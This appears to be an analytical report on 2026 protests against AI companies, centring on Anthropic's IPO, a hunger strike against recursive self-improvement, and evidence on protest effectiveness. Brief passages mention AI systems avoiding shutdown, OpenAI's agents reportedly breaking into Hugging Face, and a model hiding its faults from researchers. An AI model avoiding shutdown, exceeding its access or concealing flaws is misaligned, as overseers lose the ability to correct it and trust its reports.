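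Irreplaceable, the non-profit behind the walkout, had launched only that August. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions, and it wants federal laws on AI. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke outside OpenAI, so people who fear extinction were sharing a platform with people who worry about water and corporate power. They could still disagree later about when a halt should end. PauseAI wants a halt until someone can show that frontier models are safe, whereas the kind of freeze Irreplaceable wants could end as soon as Congress passed a law, even if nobody had solved alignment.

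### What Anthropic told investors

Companies must disclose their main risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic warned investors that powerful AI might act independently and, without proper restraint, create "catastrophic or existential risks", as Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of because shareholders find it harder to sue over disclosed risks, so the warning is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. But it is hard to dismiss as marketing, since the law punishes companies that mislead investors.

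The protesters cared most about the passage on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that has dramatically accelerated progress, and accounts differ on whether the company said it had crossed that threshold. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, writes that Anthropic claimed to have passed a threshold that would require precautions against recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that "we may imminently meet" the definition.

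A direct quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase, but both accounts could be accurate. Pho dates the filing to October and Davis to November. Companies usually amend these filings before trading begins, so Anthropic may have used stronger wording in a later version.

Neither wording means that Claude was designing its successors without people. The institute also cites the filing for the figure that Claude was writing more than 90% of its own code, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in June that people were better at this than Claude.

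### The New York lobby and the statement of 18 November

On 9 November about a dozen people walked into the lobby of Anthropic's New York office with a banner that read "Block the IPO", while another dozen or two protested on the street. The protesters came from Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit, and objected to AI billionaires and the share sale. The photographer Pak (2026) records in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* that police arrived after about fifteen minutes and told everyone to leave or face arrest. Police arrested the five who stayed and sat down.

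Pak saw a few people, probably Anthropic employees, push angrily past the protesters, while others behind them smiled and took pictures. This is one of the few accounts from someone other than a protest leader of how people inside an AI company's building reacted to a protest.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Future of Life Institute announced a statement against Anthropic signed by well-known people. It included the sentence "We must curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, several Nobel laureates, and the institute's own leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre.

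The institute presented the statement as a condemnation of the race to recursive self-improvement. Davis describes it as the work of prominent accelerationists, people who want AI to advance faster, along with other figures who thought Anthropic disingenuous about safety. Someone who suspects Anthropic of using safety rules to shut out competitors could agree with the sentence about political influence, and so could someone who fears extinction, though the two would want nearly opposite laws. The signatures are therefore good evidence of opposition to Anthropic, but not of agreement about recursive self-improvement.

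Tegmark called Anthropic the guiltiest of the AI companies and accused it of warning about extinction in public while boasting to investors "in private" about its progress towards recursive self-improvement. His charge of inconsistency has some force, because Dario Amodei had written in September that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Anyone could read the filing, though, so the charge of secrecy is weaker. Aguirre asked Anthropic to stop the work immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

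### The protests on the first day of trading

More than 100 people gathered in the rain outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street on 19 November, while the company's shares went on sale in New York at $83. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026), an AFP report, put the number at around a hundred. The protesters' worries ranged from a financial bubble in AI to labs using models they cannot control to speed up their own research, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). David Krueger gave a speech. In March, he had hoped to turn the anger over OpenAI's Pentagon contract into a broad coalition.

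By half past two most of the crowd had gone home. Police had handcuffed at least four people for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, who had sat beside those doors for 30 days in 2025 without blocking them. The protesters who remained chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one of them away. A police lieutenant told Pho that officers would give all four a ticket and a court date and then release them.

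Police made a similar number of arrests the same day at a separate protest in New York. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least four people tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq exchange in Times Square, where Amodei was attending the opening bell. The organisers, Stop Funding Billionaires, objected that insiders could sell their shares while pension funds would bear the losses if the AI boom collapsed. One of the people arrested also condemned military use of Anthropic's models. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists nine groups at the protest, including climate campaigners and the city's Democratic Socialists. Some protesters carried signs that read "Freeze AI".

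### Jacob Coxon joins the crowd

The San Francisco crowd included Jacob Coxon, the departing researcher whose criticism Evan Hubinger had endorsed. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reports that Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) places all three years at Anthropic, but Coxon's own post fits Hopkins's version, because Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

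His posts accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. About 100 million people saw them, far more than any protest outside an AI company had reached.

Protesters had spent three years asking employees to quit and speak up, and this former employee had done both and then joined them. There is no sign that a protest persuaded him to leave. His presence made it harder to argue that the protesters did not understand the technology, though by resigning he had given up whatever influence he had over it.

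### Why the protesters now wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement

The protesters in San Francisco mainly demanded that the government ban recursive self-improvement, or that the labs stop it voluntarily. In March, protesters had marched from the same building to ask for a promise to pause all frontier AI development. The organisers do not seem to have published a full explanation of the change, but the events of the autumn suggest several reasons for it.

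The most obvious change was that the danger had become concrete. Recursive self-improvement was already Michaël Trazzi's greatest fear in 2025, but he was describing something he expected before 2030. By November 2026 protesters could quote Anthropic's own filing. The Future of Life Institute also cited a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as evidence that AI had nearly doubled the speed of AI development.

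Aguirre argued that once AI systems can improve themselves or build their successors, people will lose the ability to monitor, understand or control them. If he is right, a government that waits for clear signs of danger before pausing AI development may no longer be able to act on them.

The request is also smaller, because the labs could keep selling their existing models and perhaps train new ones with human researchers in charge. A law would bind every American lab at once, which matters because no lab chief had made the conditional pause pledge. Amodei had partly conceded the point with the words "if at all".

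It is hard to say what to ban. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei called recursive self-improvement a broad spectrum of activities. At one end, labs have used AI for years to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human involvement or understanding. He wrote that no AI can do this yet but one may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow it.

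Press accounts of the protest show the same problem. Pho described recursive self-improvement as AI systems that design, train or refine themselves, while KQED described it as AI that autonomously builds its own successor. The labs arguably already have the first kind of system but not the second. A ban based on Pho's description would disrupt how every frontier lab works. A ban based on KQED's would forbid something that Amodei already says nobody should do, and the labs could keep automating research tasks until very little was left for people. The disagreement is about where between these two descriptions the law should draw a line, which the demand to "ban recursive self-improvement" does not specify.

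### Raemon's case against Anthropic's plan

Raemon, a longtime LessWrong writer who said he had tried for years to judge Anthropic on its merits, was among those who announced that they would protest. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026), he credits Amodei with real convictions and accepts that the company's employees work hard on safety. He objects that alignment may be so hard that their whole strategy cannot work, though he does not accuse them of thinking it is easy.

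As Raemon understands the strategy, partly from conversations with employees, Anthropic wants to race to the limit of what it can safely align, stop there, and use the strongest AI it can trust to improve the world's position, rather than align a vastly superhuman AI directly. He thinks this could conceivably succeed, but it requires a company to recognise the limit while moving towards it at full speed, and then to stop when going further would be most tempting.

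Raemon doubts that Anthropic can do this, because people, and start-up founders especially, are usually too optimistic about their own plans. That optimism normally does little harm, since a start-up that misses its most ambitious goal may still build something useful, but here misjudging the edge even once could be fatal. He also believes that Anthropic makes its rivals more reckless, and that OpenAI would be less committed to recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less committed to it. He concludes that employees need a very strong reason to keep doing their jobs when they could be arguing with their managers or asking politicians for laws that would stop every lab.

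This is a better argument than the claim that Anthropic is insincere, because it applies even if everyone there means well. But its evidence is weak, since founders' general overconfidence does not show how far Anthropic in particular has misjudged its abilities. A commenter on Raemon's post asked how he could convince anyone without examples of Claude misbehaving, when outsiders had seen worse behaviour from OpenAI's models.

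That objection also creates a problem for Anthropic. Amodei wrote in the November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on the company being able to notice if it is wrong. If a model became able to hide its faults before researchers could detect them, Anthropic might never see the evidence that should make it stop.

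### Anthropic's best answer

Anthropic does not seem to have replied to Raemon, but Amodei's essay contains most of what it could say. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and secure their models, and that a careful company can also improve the others. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

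He admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. This does more harm than good if even the best existing safety practices are far from good enough.

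Amodei's most direct answer to the charge of overconfidence is that Anthropic no longer relies on its own judgement alone. It has begun working with the outside evaluators he promised in September, and people who do not share the founders' optimism may notice danger sooner. But the evaluators can only report what they find, and Anthropic still decides for itself whether to stop. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs inside a company, but none exists yet.

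A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) made a numerical case for continuing. The commenter supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops alone, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, the overall chance is 70%, so stopping looks like a mistake.

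Raemon would dispute both figures behind this result. If Anthropic has overrated itself and its true chance is 65%, and if competition from Anthropic makes its rivals hurry and lowers their chance from 60% to 50%, then continuing gives an average of 57.5%, slightly worse than stopping. Fairly small changes in the two figures reverse the answer, and nobody can measure either one. The calculation also leaves out a law that stops everyone, which is what Raemon and Aguirre want most.

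### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Callender, who is 22, began his hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, almost fourteen months after Reichstadter ended his. He had protested at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months. One of his signs asked Anthropic to stop doing a "really stupid idea", a play on RSI, the initials of recursive self-improvement.

He published eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one of them came true. In TechSpot's account they are:

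1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic halts all its AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two powers.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.
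5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human thinking.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set for himself.

Reichstadter had asked one company to give up its main work or explain itself. Callender asked much less of Anthropic. The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources or avoid being switched off, state how long researchers have discussed extinction, and describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had already told investors that AI might pose an existential risk, and Callender was asking it to tell its customers something similar. The company could reasonably object to the heading,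 but it would be harder to argue that only shareholders need to know about the risk.

Callender's eight conditions do not quite match his slogan. Anthropic could give up recursive self-improvement without meeting any of them, because the second requires it to stop all AI development and spend most of its money on lobbying. Callender also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom's office and ask for a special legislative session on recursive self-improvement, but such a session is not one of the conditions either.

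A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender on the second day, planning to fast for four days. On 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, several supporters sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment.

Callender reportedly said that he spoke with several Anthropic employees and with people he took to be connected to the investment firm a16z, and that they responded favourably. The evidence is thin because it is his own account and comes second-hand from InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on another website's story.

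InternetUA seems to have garbled another of his remarks. It reported that he wanted to spare Anthropic bad publicity by not fasting for more than 40 days. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes him as saying "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days", which is closer to a threat. A fast that long would be extremely dangerous, and his own health limits might end it much earlier.

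Several reports also miscounted the days. Ferreira and TechSpot said on 27 November that the strike was in its third day, and InternetUA repeated this on the 28th. According to Callender's own posts, 26 November was the fourth day, and Davis correctly called the 27th the fifth. The mistaken reports probably took the count from an earlier story without updating it.

The latest report of Callender outside the building is for 2 December, which Pho counted as the tenth day. No published account seems to confirm whether he has continued since then, but if he has, 6 December is the fourteenth day.

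### The training delay

On 30 November, the eighth day of the strike, Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

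Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from pretraining to safety and security work. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, as an alternative to banning recursive self-improvement. Developers could still use AI to help build AI, but they would have to wait before using each generation to work on the next.

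Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said the delay would probably put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one training run while its other research continued. The 14-day wait looked more useful. The group's model suggested that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

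These figures depend on an uncertain model, which Lifland thought slightly understated the effect of the training delay. They also measure only time, so two or three days could understate the benefit if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake delay. Outsiders cannot easily check, though the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

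Wright mentions reports that some Anthropic employees had begun to doubt whether the company could put safety first while it had a duty to its new shareholders.

No public evidence links the delay to the protests. Amodei did not mention them as a reason when he announced the delay, and neither Lotz nor Wright connected the two in their reports. The timing does not establish a link either, because the company had planned to begin pretraining in November and may have decided to postpone it before Callender stopped eating. Concern among Anthropic's staff is a more plausible influence than a few protesters outside, but there is no direct evidence for that either.

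If the protests had influenced the delay, Anthropic would have had a reason not to say so. Shortly after the share sale, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", and two weeks later he could hardly have credited a hunger striker for the delay. The delay met none of Callender's eight conditions, and Callender continued his fast after Amodei announced it.

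## What the protests have changed, as far as it can be measured

A protest outside an AI company can have at least five kinds of result: turnout, press coverage, a shift in public opinion, government action, and a change in the company's behavior. The evidence gets weaker in that order. There are rough head counts for turnout and lists of articles for press coverage, but the available polls include no questions about the protests, and the evidence on laws and company decisions consists of single episodes.

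### Attendance

The table compares organisers' figures with those of reporters and other observers. A dash means that no organisers' count seems to be available.

| Protest | Organisers | Reporters and other observers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, London, May 2023 | Hoped for up to 30 | Foot: two |
| Microsoft, Brussels, May 2023 | — | Volpicelli: five |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, February 2024 | — | Dozens |
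| London, May 2024 | — | TIME: about 20 |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, May 2024 | — | About a dozen |
| DeepMind, London, June 2025 | Expected more than 100 | About 60; Transformer: a few dozen |
| London march, 28 February 2026 | More than 300 | Transformer: about 300 at the peak |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, 3 March 2026 | — | Platformer: about three dozen; Snappr News: 50 to 75 |
| San Francisco march, 21 March 2026 | Nearly 200 | Campbell: dozens |
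| San Francisco march, 11 July 2026 | About 400 | Hunter: hundreds; Sloan: low hundreds |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | — | About two dozen |
| Anthropic, New York, 9 November 2026 | — | Pak: two or three dozen |
| Anthropic, San Francisco, 19 November 2026 | — | Pho: more than 100 |
| Nasdaq, New York, 19 November 2026 | — | Pak (2026), in *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*: several dozen |

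None of these counts seems to have a stated method, such as marking heads on a photograph. That matters most for the March 2026 march, because "dozens" could mean 40 people or 150. Organisers do not always exaggerate. Their figure for the London march is close to Transformer's, and Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, gave its higher figure of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly.

Miller (2026) writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. That fits the first and last counts, about 20 people in November 2023 and about 300 in February 2026, which is just under four doublings in 28 months. But a commenter on Miller's post pointed out that turnout did not grow between November 2023 and May 2024, and that about half of the 300 marchers came from Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms. If only the other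 150 were there to ask for a pause, the doubling time is nearly ten months. There are too few data points to distinguish steady exponential growth from one successful coalition march.

If attendance had doubled every seven months, a protest would have drawn about 600 people by the end of September 2026, but none of the later counts is close to that. Attendance in San Francisco fell between July and November, though the July march was on a Saturday and the November protest was on a wet Thursday.

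Miller also describes a scenario in which a million people protest in London after an AI disaster and the prime minister opens talks on a pause. The commenter put the chance of the doubling continuing at 50%, of a big enough disaster at 10%, and of a government response at 10%, or about 0.5% for the whole sequence. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much the plan depends on events outside the group's control.

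### Press attention

PauseAI lists media coverage by outlets including WIRED, Politico, The Verge and Bloomberg, though the first entry is a TIME article the group wrote itself. Miller adds coverage of the February 2026 march by MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. The protests plainly caused most of these reports, so press attention is the easiest result to attribute to them. But a list of outlets does not show how many people read the articles, or whether the articles left them worried about AI or amused by the protesters.

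*The power of protest in the media* (Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar, 2024) analysed British news coverage of climate protests and concluded that activists' choice of strategy may affect both how much coverage they get and how favourable it is. Campaigners may therefore have to choose between more coverage and more favourable coverage. Nobody seems to have done a similar analysis for AI protests, although the articles are easy to collect.

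There is also evidence that protest can make people look for information. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a study by Sisco and colleagues in which online searches about the climate crisis rose steeply in 46 countries after the school strikes of 2019. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has a reason to select encouraging studies. Millions of children joined those strikes, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of a crowd of 100 on Howard Street.

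### No study of the AI protests themselves

No survey experiment, opinion poll or media analysis about the AI protests seems to exist. The director of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wrote in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists on how to mobilize around AI governance".

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the closest study available, reports how 1,063 people reacted to different warnings about AI. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and the risk of extinction had the least, in every demographic group. This suggests that groups that lead with extinction may mobilise fewer people, though respondents were reacting to a message in a survey, not to a march or a hunger strike. A movement that needs a few hundred very committed people may also do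 well with a message that doesn't move the average respondent. PauseAI UK already talks about job losses and autonomous weapons, partly to lead into the subject of extinction.

YouGov's *Protests* (2026) surveyed 1,140 adult US citizens in the spring about which protest tactics they find acceptable. Marches and rallies were always or usually acceptable to 82%, picketing to 69% and sit-ins to 67%, but only 18% accepted protesters locking themselves to structures, and 12% accepted blocking traffic. Judging by these figures, most Americans would not object to the marches but would probably dislike Stop AI's blockades. The published questions do not cover AI or hunger strikes, and a tactic can work even if people disapprove of it.

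### What large protests have done to votes

People who support a cause are more likely to protest for it, so a link between protest and opinion does not show which caused the other. Several studies use the weather to avoid this problem. Rain keeps people at home, and unusual rain on a given day should be unrelated to local politics. If places that stayed dry on the day of a nationwide protest later moved further towards the protesters' side than places where it rained, the protest probably caused the difference.

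Michael Dickens collected the best of these studies for an online review, *Do protests work?* He discloses that he donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. The table gives the estimated differences between places with good and bad weather.

| Protest | Outcome | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Environmental attitudes | +0.90 |
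| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates | +2.48 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 |
| Violent civil rights protests, 1960s | Vote share among white voters | −5.56 |

Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter result because the study failed a basic check. Rain in the weeks before the protests began seemed to predict votes almost as well as rain during them, which should be impossible if the protests caused the change in votes. The Tea Party study passed a much tougher version of the same check, using 627 other dates.

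Dickens combined the results for the other three peaceful protests and estimated a gain of 1.59 points (standard error 0.48), so the true figure probably lies between about 0.6 and 2.5. He found that the estimate would halve, to 0.80 points, if an equal number of studies had gone unpublished because they found nothing. He is 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, which seems fair on this evidence.

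He is much less sure that the results apply elsewhere, because all these protests were large, nationwide and American. The Tea Party study implies about 12.6 extra votes per protester. If a march of 200 people in San Francisco worked equally well, it would move only roughly 2,500 votes. Even that estimate is generous, because the Tea Party had sympathetic candidates on the ballot across the country. Voters also don't decide whether Anthropic trains its next model.

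The result for violent protests is a warning, but it does not apply directly either, because it concerns riots involving many people, whereas one man allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI still faced questions about him. Nobody appears to have polled the public on whether the attack changed their view of either group.

### Disruption and the radical flank effect

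A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. In the AI protest movement, the main question is whether Stop AI's blockades help or hurt PauseAI.

The best-known evidence comes from Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and oil terminals. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* used YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people before, during and after a wave of protests in spring 2022, and found no fall in support for climate policies. A critic on the forum thread *Protest movements* argued that the design was open to bias, including people giving answers they thought respectable. The researchers replied that only 18% of the public supported the protests, so there was little social pressure to sound favourable, and that a strong bias of that kind should have produced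 an apparent rise in support, which they had not found. Their answer is reasonable, but the survey may also have been too small to detect a change.

After Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway that November, support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support* interprets this as a positive radical flank effect, because people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support Friends of the Earth more. However, the COP27 climate summit took place the same month and could have raised support for any environmental group. The study had no comparison group that had heard about the summit but not the blockades.

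In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads about a protest. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes an experiment in which 485 people in Britain read an invented newspaper story about a campaign that was nonviolent, violent, or had a radical flank. In some experiments on radical flanks, the flank raises support for the moderates, and in others it mainly lowers support for the radicals. In a 2025 study described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, people liked extreme protesters less than moderate ones, but reading about the extreme protesters raised concern about climate change more than reading about the moderate ones did.

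Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from the largest experiment, for which the researchers published their plan beforehand. They picked 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests at random, favouring those with more readers, and compared 2,573 people who had each read one with 649 who had read none. Those who had read an article were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem. Their support for environmental policies was 3 percentage points higher than the baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5 points lower than the baseline of 54%. Concern about climate change and willingness to act did not measurably change.

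The rise in policy support is less certain than it sounds. With groups of that size, a 3-point gap between two percentages could easily arise by chance, so the researchers presumably got extra precision from more detailed answers or statistical adjustment. They lean towards seeing the protests as beneficial overall. Of twelve colleagues they asked, six agreed that the policy result mattered more, one thought the identity result did, and five would not choose.

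The most consistent finding is that protests draw attention to their issue. After the animal rights group Animal Rising disrupted the 2023 Grand National horse race, Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the public thought about the issue more. The evidence on whether attitudes changed was mixed.

Much of this may not apply to AI. Social Change Lab suspects that radicals help moderates most in large movements where the public can easily tell the two apart. After the M25 protests, more than nine in ten British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. PauseAI and Stop AI are far less well known, and their names are easy to confuse. Someone who reads about protesters chaining the doors at OpenAI may blame both groups or not learn the name of either.

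OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025, after alleged threats by a Stop AI co-founder, raised questions about the pitfalls of building a protest movement around AI safety, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. None of the experiments on roadblocks tested anything comparable to such threats.

### What it would take to measure a protest of 200

Suppose 50% of the public supports a pause, and a pollster wants to know whether a protest raised that to 52%. The pollster surveys one random group before the protest and another afterwards. By the usual standards, a false alarm should occur only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and the survey should catch a real change 80% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is

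(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. The middle part measures how much answers vary from person to person, and the 0.02 is the change the pollster hopes to detect. Because the 0.02 is squared, detecting a change half as big takes four times as many people.

Two national polls of the usual size, about 1,000 respondents each, could reliably detect a change of about 6 points or more. That is more than twice the largest effect listed above for peaceful protests, and those protests were nationwide.

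A 2-point rise in support among American adults would mean more than 5 million people changing their minds, or over 25,000 for each of 200 protesters. It makes more sense to look for an effect in one city. If one San Franciscan in twenty heard about the protest, and support rose by 10 points among those who did, which would be an impressive result, support across the city would rise by half a point. Detecting that rise would take two surveys of about 157,000 people each, which together would need nearly half the city's adults.

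Interviewing the same people before and after a protest requires a smaller sample than interviewing different people each time. If only one person in ten changes their answer in either direction, about 2,000 people would be enough to detect a 2-point rise. But they would also have seen other news about AI between the two interviews, and a larger sample would not separate the effect of that news from the effect of the protest.

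The practical solution is to copy Vandeweerdt's trial and randomly assign people to read about an AI protest or about something else. This would show how the coverage affects readers, but not how many people read it. Researchers could also vary the story to compare a march with a hunger strike or a blockade. Cost may be one reason nobody has run such a trial. Social Change Lab's proposal budgeted about $13,000 to recruit participants, which works out to $4 to $8 each. At that price, two groups of 9,800 would cost about $80,000 to $160,000, while PauseAI UK's total spending is around £100,000 a year.

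The proposal was for a survey with eight versions, each given to at most about 200 people. That is enough to reliably detect differences of about 14 points, which might be adequate for comparing very different messages but not for finding the small effects protests usually have.

### Why the 2026 polls cannot be credited to protesters

American opinion moved against AI while the protests were growing. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. There are several reasons not to link this shift to the protests.

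Much of the public worry about AI came before any large protest. In an August 2023 poll listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development. The first pickets, three months earlier, had drawn two to six people. In Britain, the Campaign for AI Safety reported in autumn 2023 that a poll for the campaign group ControlAI had found 60% support for a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Protests in London were attracting about 20 people at the time.

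The later rise of 11 points does not fit well with the dates of the protests either. Most of the year it covers had passed before the marches of February and March 2026. For much of that year, the largest recent protest at an AI company was the gathering of about 60 people at Google DeepMind.

People also had many other reasons to change their minds. Quinnipiac University (2026), which ran the March poll, linked Americans' concerns to AI in the workplace, politics, the military and data centres. People could also form opinions from their own experience of using AI or losing work to it. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* reports a survey in which the share who used tools such as ChatGPT rose from 48% to 56% in about three months, while 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

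Worry about AI may also lead people to protest. Miller expects AI progress to be the main cause of PauseAI's growth, and says the group's job is to organise existing worry, not to create more. If he is right, attendance and worry would rise together even if the protests persuaded nobody.

Protests against data centres are a useful comparison because they are more widespread and concern a specific local project. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in the summer of 2026, up 12 points in a few months. Their broader views of AI stayed stable. The share who thought the government regulated AI too little went from 65% to 68% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) detailed results, but with about 1,300 people in each survey, that difference could easily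 be chance. The protests may have helped turn people against data centres, or new construction may have caused both the protests and the opposition. The marches at company offices produced no visible change in general opinion of AI over the same months.

Protesters may still help turn an existing worry about AI into a political issue. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. There was a lot of concern to mobilise, but the ranking does not show who caused the rise.

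### Law and policy

No government has adopted the pause that most of these protesters want. PauseAI UK has achieved the clearest political results. Its campaign led to the letter from 63 parliamentarians and helped bring about a debate in December 2025. Both came largely from lobbying, and nobody has measured how much the street protests added. The group also showed MPs a documentary about California's AI safety bill and is proposing amendments to a British cyber security bill. When Miller listed these achievements, the commenter asked how many MPs had come to the screening, and recalled hearing that it was one or two.

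Evidence from other movements is also weak. Dickens notes that Social Change Lab, which is broadly optimistic about protest, had low confidence that protests influence policy or policymakers' beliefs. The Climate Emergency Fund cites a study by Muñoz and colleagues in which American states with more climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after the researchers controlled for residents' ideology. But states differ in many other ways, and people may be more likely to protest in states that are already cutting emissions.

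Opponents of data centres have achieved more. Gizmodo reports that project cancellations quadrupled in 2025 because of local resistance, and by summer 2026 New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. These opponents asked local and state authorities to refuse particular buildings, which officials can do without other countries' agreement, whereas a treaty on frontier AI needs the agreement of governments that have never heard from the protesters at AI companies. Success against data centres might slow AI development by limiting computing power, but it is not evidence that pickets at Anthropic work.

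### Evidence that a company changed course

Companies make announcements all the time, and in 2026 activists protested at an AI company in at least six of the first eleven months. Almost any decision would therefore have come soon after some protest. To show that a protest caused it, someone would need better evidence than the order of events:

1. **A change of plan.** Documents or statements from before the protest show that the company intended to do something else.
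2. **A close match.** The company does what the protesters asked, ideally including a detail that nobody else had requested.
3. **Testimony.** People involved in the decision, or records from the time, give the protest as a reason.
4. **A comparison.** A similar company under the same commercial and political pressure, but without the protests, does not make the change.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, comes closest to meeting them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work, and some resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract, as they had asked. An executive reportedly told staff that the backlash had hurt the company. But these protesters worked for Google, which could not easily replace them.

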